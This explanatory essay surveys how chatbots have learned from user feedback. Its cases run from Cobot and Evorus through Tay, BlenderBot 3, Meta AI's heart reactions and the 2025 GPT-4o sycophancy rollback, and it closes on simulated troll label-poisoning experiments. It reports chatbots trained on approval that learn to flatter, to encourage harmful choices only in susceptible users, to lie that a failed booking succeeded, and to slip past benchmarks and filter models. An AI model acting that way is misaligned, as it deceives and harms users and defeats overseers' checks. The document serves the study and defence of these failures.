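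As expected, a few enthusiasts gave far more feedback than most users. Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, but 218 of them gave 20 or fewer. One person, User M, gave 594, or 19% of the feedback. User M loved roll calls, and the policy for this user chose them 99% of the time, while a random policy would choose them 22% of the time. If Cobot gave everyone present equal weight, it would choose roll calls about 30% of the time for a group of User M and nine people without clear preferences. When User M left, Cobot went back to choosing more evenly.

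For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random, because they had no preference or had given too little feedback to show one. A few policies depended on the situation. For example, User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several.

The average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations: novelty wears off, and satisfied users see no need to keep rewarding an agent that already does what they want. They point out that User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, gave less feedback over time even though Cobot had learned their preferences. Total feedback, including punishments, also fell, so users weren't simply switching from praise to complaints.

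However, either satisfaction or boredom could explain this decline in feedback. The researchers could have tested this by having Cobot keep acting at random for some users and checking whether their feedback declined as quickly. Without this comparison, the study shows that Cobot's behaviour came to match the rewards, but not that people enjoyed interacting with it more.

Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, report complaints from some users that Cobot had increased the amount of unwanted text in the room. The researchers gave users a command to silence it for a while, and let selected regulars order it to ignore particular people. Much of this text came from people asking for Cobot's statistics aloud, so the complaints are weak evidence about the learning.

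### Chorus and Evorus, where workers voted before the user saw a reply

Cobot's users could react only after it had acted. In Chorus, paid workers read the user's message, typed possible replies and voted on which ones to send before the user saw any of them. *Powering Spoken Language Interactions With the Crowd* (Lasecki, Ritter and Bigham, 2014) suggested that votes on competing replies would be natural training data for a program that ranks replies automatically.

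*Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes the first month of public use, in May and June 2016. Fifty-nine users, recruited partly through university mailing lists, held 320 conversations on Google Hangouts, a messaging service. They asked about topics including gifts, airline baggage rules and what to eat after dental surgery. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, and each conversation cost $5.05 on average. The first reply took 72 seconds on average, but came within a minute in 60% of conversations.

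Evorus, released in March 2017, added automated programs that proposed replies alongside the workers, and another that voted. *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018) reports on 281 conversations with 80 users.

#### One turn in Evorus

In one recorded conversation, a user asked about the weather in Afghanistan, a worker asked which city, and the user answered "Kabul". At that stage of the project, Evorus handled a message like this as follows:

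1. It asked two chatbots for a reply: the one it ranked highest for this message, and another that it picked at random. Workers could also type replies of their own.
2. Workers saw all the candidates, with labels showing which came from chatbots, and voted on them. A vote in favour counted as 1 and a vote against as −0.5. Workers automatically voted for their own proposals.
3. Evorus sent a reply once its score reached 0.4 times the number of active workers. An automated reply also needed two human votes. In this case, the workers approved a forecast for Kabul from a program called Weather Bot.
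4. Evorus removed the other candidates, so that nobody would approve a reply to an old message.
5. It used the result to update its ranking of the chatbots.

The ranking multiplies two numbers. The first is an estimate of how often workers accept the chatbot's replies:

$$\frac{\text{accepted replies} + 24.9}{\text{user messages since the chatbot joined} + 83}$$

The constants start every new chatbot at 0.30 and prevent a few early votes from changing that value much. The value rises to 0.34 if workers accept ten of the chatbot's replies during the next 20 user messages, and falls to 0.24 if they accept none. The second number measures how closely the current message resembles those that the chatbot has already answered successfully. A specialist such as Weather Bot needs it because the first number falls whenever people talk about something else.

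Picking the other chatbot at random retests low-ranked chatbots in case they have improved or the ranking was wrong. Li's film bot had to try answers it rated lower for the same reason, but Evorus could experiment with less harm to users because workers stopped most of the bad replies.

At first, Evorus ranked Weather Bot first for only 47% of messages about the weather, but never for a message about anything else. It ranked a restaurant program first for 20% of messages about restaurants. Both programs had started with three example messages each, and the researchers expected them to cover more messages as workers approved more of their replies.

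#### How much work the automation saved

The voting program learned from 2,356 messages that Chorus workers had voted on. The three most useful predictors of whether a message was good were based on the record of the worker who proposed it. At the program's default setting, workers had also approved 74% of the messages it approved, barely better than the 71% it would have reached by approving everything. The researchers raised the figure to 82% by letting the program vote only when it was fairly confident, and they also required at least one human vote.

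To measure the savings, the researchers turned off all the automation for about three months and compared the two periods.

| | Workers only | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies written by chatbots | 0% | 12.4% |
| Human votes in favour per accepted message | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Cost per message | $0.211 | $0.142 |

Automation reduced human voting by about 14% and the cost per message by about 33%. The periods compared covered different months and partly different users, so some of the difference in cost may have other causes. In the last phase, the researchers randomly chose half of the conversations for automation, which allows a much better comparison. But that phase included only 39 conversations, and only 13 users filled in the satisfaction survey. Their average rating was 4.5 out of 5 with automation and 4.0 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

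Huang and colleagues also had Mechanical Turk workers rate about 50 conversations with automated replies and about 50 without, and concluded that automation had not made conversations worse. Satisfaction was slightly higher with automation (3.57 against 3.47), but clarity fell from 4.04 to 3.74 and responsiveness from 3.88 to 3.52. I would expect loosely fitting replies to lower these two scores.

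Votes were also a poor measure of a reply's usefulness. When an automated reply needed only one human vote, the most successful program was Filler Bot, which ignored the conversation and chose at random from 13 stock phrases. Workers accepted 42% of its proposals, compared with 31% to 33% for the programs that tried to find a relevant reply. A phrase like "Can you provide some more details?" is seldom wrong. After the researchers raised the requirement to two votes, a program that reused workers' earlier answers did best. An agent trained on whether its replies are acceptable may therefore learn to say little of substance.

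#### Bad workers, and too few workers to stop them

Huang and colleagues sorted the malicious workers in Chorus into three types. One type, *inappropriate workers*, insulted users or gave deliberately useless answers, such as a link to a comedy video when a user asked how to back up a database. The researchers found only two such incidents. Another type, *flirters*, wanted to know too much about the user. One falsely claimed that Chorus had to verify the user's real name, but the researchers believe that most flirters meant well.

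*Spammers* submitted many meaningless contributions. About 95% of workers had at least 60% of their messages accepted, and the researchers found a few spammers among the rest. They usually sent vague messages such as "yeah" or "how are you". One worker posted the letter "a" 50 times on a shared notice board, which had no voting. Spammers who voted for almost everything did more damage, because they let other people's poor replies through.

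Voting couldn't stop bad replies when too few workers were present. Workers joined a conversation one by one, and to avoid long waits, Chorus sent replies without approval when only one or two were there. The Evorus rule had the same effect, because with two workers a reply needed a score of 0.8 and the proposer's own vote was worth 1. In Evorus, 78% of workers' messages came when at least three workers were active, so the other 22% were sent without another worker's approval.

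Even with five workers, the maximum, Evorus had limited protection against bad replies. The required score was then 2, so a bad reply needed only one vote besides the proposer's. The vote of a single spammer who approved everything was enough, unless another worker voted against the reply first. With three workers, two votes in favour could send a reply even if the third worker voted against it (1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the required score was 1.2). A higher threshold would have been safer, but users would have waited longer for good replies.

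Workers could not all honestly give the same answer to some questions. A user who asked where Chorus was could get the answer "the United Kingdom" in one conversation and "Florida" in another. When another user asked who should be the Democratic candidate for president, workers sent some answers favouring Bernie Sanders and others favouring Hillary Clinton. Training on these replies would teach an agent to contradict itself, even though the workers had done nothing wrong.

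Users could also be malicious. One sent the workers sexual content, hate speech and threats over nearly three conversations, apparently believing that Chorus was a machine. When the user realised that people were answering, they apologised and behaved normally. If this reaction is typical, fully automated agents should attract more abuse than Chorus did.

### Tay, and what Microsoft left unexplained

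Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, in March 2016. The BBC's *Tay* reported that the chatbot soon denied the Holocaust and that Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. By then the chatbot had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tay (chatbot)*. There is little public evidence that users taught Tay to be racist, although it is often cited as the classic example of this.

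Microsoft blamed Tay's offensive tweets on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had "made a critical oversight for this specific attack". Statt notes in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in detail. People from the message board 4chan are generally believed to have taken part in the attack.

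Part of what happened was that users could tell Tay to repeat a sentence, and it would post the sentence under its own name. This requires no learning. The program's replies to other people stay the same, and the developer can fix the problem by removing the command.

But eWeek also reports that Tay went from parroting users to producing racially and politically charged tweets of its own. This could have happened in several ways:

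- Microsoft may have updated the model with users' messages, so that it learned from them.
- Tay may have stored users' sentences and reused them in replies to other people.
- It may have followed the tone of one conversation and forgotten it afterwards.
- The offensive material may have been in its original training data.

Only the first two would mean that the attackers had changed Tay for everyone. Screenshots of offensive tweets can't show which explanation is correct, because the same tweet could have appeared under any of the four. Someone would need to compare how Tay answered the same harmless question from an unconnected account before and after the attack, or see Microsoft's records of what it stored and when it updated the model.

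Later researchers have described the mechanism briefly and with more confidence. Huang and colleagues write that Tay mimicked users, who realised they could influence what it would say. They saw no similar attack on Evorus, which they argue was less vulnerable because paid workers checked the replies. But Evorus's 80 users had signed consent forms, so it never faced an organised crowd of strangers.

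Tay shows that testing before release may reveal little about organised misuse. Microsoft had run stress tests and user studies and had installed filters, according to eWeek, but the attackers still succeeded in less than a day. Tay is much weaker evidence that false feedback can corrupt a model's training. Researchers have to test that by planting false feedback themselves.

### BlenderBot 3, which asked users what was wrong

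Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, mention Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. They reduced this risk by not updating the model while people were talking to it. They collected the conversations and planned to retrain the model later in large batches, after filtering out suspicious data. They released versions with 3 billion and 175 billion parameters.

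Every bot message had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A user who pressed thumbs-down could choose a reason from a menu: the message was off topic or ignored the user, was nonsensical or incorrect, was rude or inappropriate, looked like spam or advertising, or had another fault. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The user's reply could serve as a written comment or correction, much like those that Hancock's self-feeding chatbot collected from paid workers.

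Ordinary users gave little feedback. They liked 4.0% of the larger model's 9,197 messages, disliked 3.0%, and left the other 93% unrated. The smaller model received slightly fewer likes and slightly more dislikes, but the researchers warn that they collected the data at different times, so the two models may have attracted different users. Cobot's users had also given little feedback, reacting to about 5% of its actions.

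#### Did the users give good feedback?

Shuster and colleagues checked users' ratings by showing a sample of the rated messages from the smaller model to crowd workers, three for each message. They counted a message as disliked if any of the three workers disliked it, so all three had to like a message to agree with a user's like, but only one had to dislike it to agree with a dislike. The workers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. These figures depend heavily on the counting rule, so they don't show that the dislikes were more reliable.

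The figures for a single worker could be quite different. If the workers had judged independently and were all equally strict, each would have agreed with 89% of the likes (0.89³ = 0.70) and only 41% of the dislikes (1 − 0.59³ = 0.79). These are rough estimates, because workers who see the same message don't judge independently. However the workers' judgments were related, a single worker would on average have agreed with between 70% and 90% of the likes, and between 26% and 79% of the dislikes.

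A developer could still learn from the ratings, even though many of them look doubtful individually. Of the messages that users had disliked, 79% were also disliked by at least one worker, compared with only 30% of the messages that users had liked.

A disagreement also doesn't prove that the user was wrong, since the crowd workers had to guess what the user wanted. Shuster and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement came from hostile users and planned to investigate. The check covered only messages that users had chosen to rate, so it left out people who found the bot dull and quit without rating anything.

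Users wrote rude or inappropriate messages more often than the bot did. By majority vote, crowd workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be bad and classed 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of everything users wrote. In the same evaluation, they put none of the smaller model's bad messages in that category. Users who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write another, and the researchers used this pattern when they tested troll-detection methods on these conversations.

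#### Training on the collected data

The version that Meta released in 2022 had already learned from feedback given by the paid workers in Xu's experiments. Meta trained its successor, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from the public website. Meta's paper *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that people judged BlenderBot 3x better than BlenderBot 3. It describes the result as a proof of concept and acknowledges that problems remained in conversations with both versions. It also notes that feedback becomes harder to give as models overtake the average person in many areas.

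This is the clearest evidence among the four cases that an agent can improve by learning from the public. It doesn't show how much the buttons contributed, because the users' conversations could have helped even without ratings. A developer could measure the ratings' contribution by training one copy of the agent on the conversations alone and another on the same conversations with their ratings, then randomly assigning new users to one or the other. Meta released the data it collected, and *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used it to study what developers can learn from users who don't press any buttons.

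## User feedback as training data for today's assistants

BlenderBot 3's users rated about 7% of its messages. On Meta AI, a later assistant from the same company, users press and hold a reply to add a heart, and only about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained an assistant on about 100,000 of these hearts. At that rate, collecting them would take about 100 million messages.

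### From a heart to a reward

Meta researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up after checking which signal best predicted whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are only correlations, and people who already like an assistant will probably both give hearts and come back.

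They then trained a reward model to predict hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. This method doesn't need pairs of answers, but it can't distinguish a bad reply from a good one that the user didn't react to. An excellent answer to a tax question gets the same label as a useless one if neither user gave a heart.

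The users who react are unusual, or at least react at unusual moments. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often gave them to close a conversation warmly. Suppose 5% of messages are companionable chat and get hearts 1.05% of the time, while the rest get them 0.05% of the time. Then one message in a thousand gets a heart overall, and more than half of the hearts come from companionable chat. Training on those hearts can carry the tone of these chats into the assistant's other replies.

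To see what this did in practice, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward a weight of 0.3. The weight of the predicted-heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
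|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Hearts per million messages rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to 19%, and it should be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts. More hearts also don't necessarily mean that people were better served. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the relationship Han and colleagues measured implies that the 28% gain would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

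The goodbyes show how the timing of feedback can distort it. People tend to give hearts when they are leaving, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the assistant learned to end conversations. In one exchange with the most heavily trained version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a cheerful farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

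### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

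OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

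OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. A user describes a bad business idea, and the model can reply honestly or with flattery. The honest reply gets 1 point more from the primary reward, and the flattering reply gets 2 points more from the thumbs reward. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the honest reply is ahead by 0.8 to 0.4. At 70% it is still ahead, by 0.7 to 0.6, but at 60% the flattering reply is ahead by 0.8 to 0.6. Starting from 80%, two changes that each reduce the primary reward's weight by 10 percentage points would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering reply score higher.

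The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not it has improved, so the test was a poor check on the new reward.

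Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. That night the company changed the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model with every conversation) to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

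#### What people inside OpenAI told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account broadly matches the company's. Of the many candidate versions engineers had made, one known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. After the release, various teams looked for the cause and concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

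The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal objection, but the employees described a much clearer warning.

The restored version also complicates the explanation. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy in March. OpenAI's first statement makes it less clear whether the signal was new, because it mentions thumbs data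 as a normal part of how the company teaches its models.

The thumbs signal probably made things worse, but almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI and its staff, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A proper test would retrain the same model without the thumbs signal and compare the two, which outsiders can't do. Meta's experiment is the nearest substitute, since it changed only the weight on hearts. The resulting assistant was more cheerful and less helpful, but Meta didn't measure whether it agreed with users who were wrong.

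OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to put more weight on long-term satisfaction. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and other companies had the same problem.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI still had an incentive to please people. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

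### Learning from what users type next

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang and colleagues labelled 3.1 million BlenderBot messages as good or bad according to what the user did next. They tried several labelling rules, trained a classifier on the labels from each, and used each classifier to choose among 20 draft replies. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with the ordinary bot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour.

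| A message counts as good if the user | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| replies with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| replies joyfully with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Training the bot to keep people talking made it more provocative without making it better, perhaps because an annoyed user often answers back. Rewarding joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages. The researchers point out that this also has a drawback if the bot starts to avoid serious subjects such as injustice. The percentages differ in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per row. Unfriendly messages would then have risen from 18 to 25, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

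All three rules made the bot ask more questions, whereas training on hearts made Meta AI ask fewer. A question invites another message, but a heart often comes at the end of a conversation, and neither signal measures whether the question was worth asking.

#### How much feedback do the logs contain?

Later studies looked for complaints and corrections in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for their logs. Their estimates of how much feedback it contains vary widely. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 17% were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) found that about 36% of follow-ups retried a request with some feedback. Liu and colleagues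 labelled 34 of the conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Jin and colleagues count a user who refines her request as giving feedback, while Peng and colleagues mostly require her to point out a fault. Automatic labelling also adds errors. On the fully hand-labelled conversations, the classifier that Liu and colleagues used missed nearly two thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise is rare in all of the studies.

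Praise can also be misleading when it appears. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were congratulating the model for answering requests it should have refused.

#### Training on complaints and corrections

Peng and colleagues sorted follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones, and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples. The model estimates the probability that a reply belongs above each of the three boundaries between the four remaining levels, and the reward is

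$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

where *y* is the level, from 1 for an outright rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets a reward of 2.6.

The larger of Peng and colleagues' two models scored 69.7% on a hard test in which an answer's style can mislead, against 62.8% for the best conventional reward model. It did worse on RewardBench, a more general test, scoring 86.0% against 95.1%. A model may well learn to look past style from real users' complaints, but Peng and colleagues also started from a newer language model than their competitors did, which could explain part of the gain.

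A very small number of unfair complaints had a large effect. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases, or 0.3% of the data, in which a user had objected to a justified refusal. For harmful requests, the smaller model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time when these labels were corrected, compared with 28.5% without the correction. Refusals are rare in WildChat, so angry users had probably supplied much of the evidence about them. The researchers say less about the correction's effect on harmless requests, for which the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

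Jin and colleagues used the content of a correction as well as its tone. For example, if a user asked for more statistics, the model rewrote its earlier answer to include them and was then trained to prefer the rewrite. In a mathematical reasoning test, this raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%. However, the users in that test were simulated, and they had access to human experts' marks showing which step of a solution was wrong. Ordinary users often won't know which step is wrong.

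Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from a similar idea. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models to imitate the answers. Showing GPT-4o-mini the WildChat complaints raised the score of one smaller model, Mistral, from 5.8 to 6.3 out of 10 on 80 short questions, but lowered it from 51.7 to 31.8 on longer and more complex requests. Training a model to supply what one user asked for only in a follow-up may make it worse at following other users' initial requests.

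The methods differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential. They also found that training on preferences worked better than imitation, which was the only method Liu used.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

It would be unethical to train a chatbot to harm real people in order to study their feedback, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated the users with language models. They repeatedly trained Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training, on conversations the simulated users had marked as especially good or bad.

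In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The most worrying result came when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded encouragement and the other 98% rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from how they described themselves, and encouraged only them. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of advice they reward and takes away 1 for the opposite. Giving everyone good advice scores 0.96 on average, while encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else good advice scores 1.00. An A/B test based on average approval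 would therefore favour the manipulative version.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, because nothing in the benchmarks resembled the users it had learned to target.

These experiments show what training will do if users behave in a certain way, but not how many real users behave that way. The researchers had a language model write susceptible characters as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. This made the characters easy to spot, although the researchers report that the result held without such an explicit cue. When simulated users were deciding whether to try something risky, those who went ahead had a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Real feedback is also much sparser. Williams and colleagues point to Wen's study of human evaluators as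 support, but that study has since been disputed.

Still, they need to assume only that some people approve of advice that harms them and that the assistant can identify those people. Remembering past conversations would help it do this, and OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### When to trust the user

User feedback has real advantages over paid rating. The user knows what she wanted, and if she needs a program to run, she will find out whether it does, which a rater with a ten-minute limit may not. A large user base is also more varied than a workforce. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that reward models consistently did better when the data came from ten times as many people. (More people also bring more topics, so the gain may not be due to their opinions.)

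That variety makes a single reward harder to justify. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues estimated that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. They therefore gave the model a summary of each user's past preferences. This should help it match each user's taste, but it also gives a model trained on approval the information it would need to single out susceptible users.

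The main weakness of user feedback is that users can report only the faults they notice. Someone who believes a wrong medical answer may give it a heart, or close the app without rating it. Paid raters share this problem and also tend to favour agreement, but a developer can train them, give them time and test them with gold questions. Developers can't do this with the public, and some users also vote dishonestly.

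Complaints therefore seem a better source of training data than approval. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a correction often identifies the problem. A heart may reflect the answer, the mood of the conversation or the fact that it was ending. In 2019, Hancock's self-feeding chatbot likewise recognised dissatisfaction much better than satisfaction. Even complaints need checking, as the 572 angry replies to refusals show.

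#### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Limiting the weight on user approval worked best at Meta. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes that appeared at 0.3, though the word "bye" was still nearly three times as common as before. Their reward model also scored justified refusals too low. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on heart reactions.

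Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of it, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful to susceptible users, but it did better on the benchmarks. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the chatbot was becoming less harmful.

Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. It reduced harmful behaviour in several settings but didn't eliminate it. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This behaviour was much harder for the second model to detect as harmful.

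For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which is a stricter rule than weighting. A farewell would then gain nothing from predicted hearts unless the user was actually leaving. The rule would depend on the helpfulness reward model, which was trained on feedback from paid raters.

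## Experiments with deliberately false feedback

Researchers simulate trolls because they can't easily ask real ones to corrupt a working assistant and then measure the damage. They take labels they believe to be right, falsify some of them by a fixed rule, and train a model on the result. These experiments show how much harm a given amount of false feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is, because the researchers choose the number of attackers.

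### Trolls and helpers in SafetyMix

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test called SafetyMix, built from the messages that Dinan's crowd workers had written at Facebook. The task is to train a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each training set has 200 messages from simulated users, who each contribute and label about ten.

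There are seven types of user. Helpers send ordinary messages and label them correctly. Trolls send ordinary messages but flip 80% of the labels, and master trolls do the same with messages written to fool a classifier. Lazy trolls choose a label at random 80% of the time. Safe trolls mark everything as safe, and unsafe trolls mark everything as unsafe. Gaslight trolls send only abusive messages that are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe.

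In each test, helpers supplied half of the data and one type of troll supplied the other half. With ordinary trolls, this made 40% of all labels false. The table shows the classifier's error on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give an error of 50%.

| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user | Filter by both | All false labels removed |
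|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

All three filters start by splitting the training data into parts. For each part, they train a model on the others and use it to predict that part's labels. The filter by message drops every message whose label differs from the prediction. The filter by user drops all messages from users whose labels differ from the predictions too often. The combined filter drops the worst users and then the doubtful messages from those who remain.

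Filtering by user alone discards correct labels, since even a troll labels a fifth of his messages correctly, and filtering by message alone misses many false labels because the model's prediction for a single message is often uncertain. The combined filter caught 83% of the ordinary trolls' false labels, compared with 68% for the filter by message. It also discarded many good labels, which is why the error rose slightly when there were no trolls.

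The kind of false label seems to matter more than the number. About 10% of the messages in the original collection are unsafe. If the training sets kept that share, safe trolls falsified about 5% of all labels and unsafe trolls about 45%, yet they did almost the same damage. Correctly labeled unsafe messages were scarce, so each one mislabeled as safe mattered more.

#### Why gaslight trolls got through

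Ju and colleagues also tried a filter that gives each message a score, which makes the failure easier to follow. Let *p* be the model's predicted probability that a message is unsafe. The trustworthiness *f* of the user's label is *p* if the user marked the message as unsafe, and 1 − *p* if the user marked it as safe. The score is

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

where *g* is the average trustworthiness of the same user's other labels, and α sets how much weight the message itself gets. The filter drops messages with low scores.

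Suppose α is 0.5 and the filter drops anything that scores below 0.5. For one message, the model rates both labels as equally likely, so *p* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.5 whatever the label. The user's other labels then decide whether the message stays. If a helper whose other labels average 0.9 sent it, the score is 0.70 and the filter keeps it. If a troll whose other labels average 0.26 sent it, the score is 0.38 and the filter drops it.

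The filter can drop a helper's correct label before a gaslight troll's false one, partly because the troll's record looks good. His abuse contains no obvious insults, so the model gives a message a *p* of perhaps 0.2. He marks it as safe, which makes *f* equal to 0.8. All his other messages are of the same kind, so *g* and the score are also 0.8. If the model also gives a helper's abusive message a *p* of 0.2, her correct label has an *f* of only 0.2, and her good record raises the score only to 0.55.

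The model makes this mistake because it learned from the same users. Half of its training data was abuse marked as safe, and it had no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. The scoring filter caught only 7% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and the error rose to 30%.

The combined filter uses the same predictions but failed somewhat differently. It caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 68% of what it removed came from trolls, so with 100 messages from each side it would have removed about 63 from trolls and 30 from helpers. If only ten or so of the helpers' messages were abusive, losing a few of those could easily raise the error from 21% to 28%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the filter by user removed no helpers' messages in this setting and still had a higher error of 38%. The figures are averages over ten runs with small training sets, so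 chance may have contributed.

#### A test on BlenderBot 3's users

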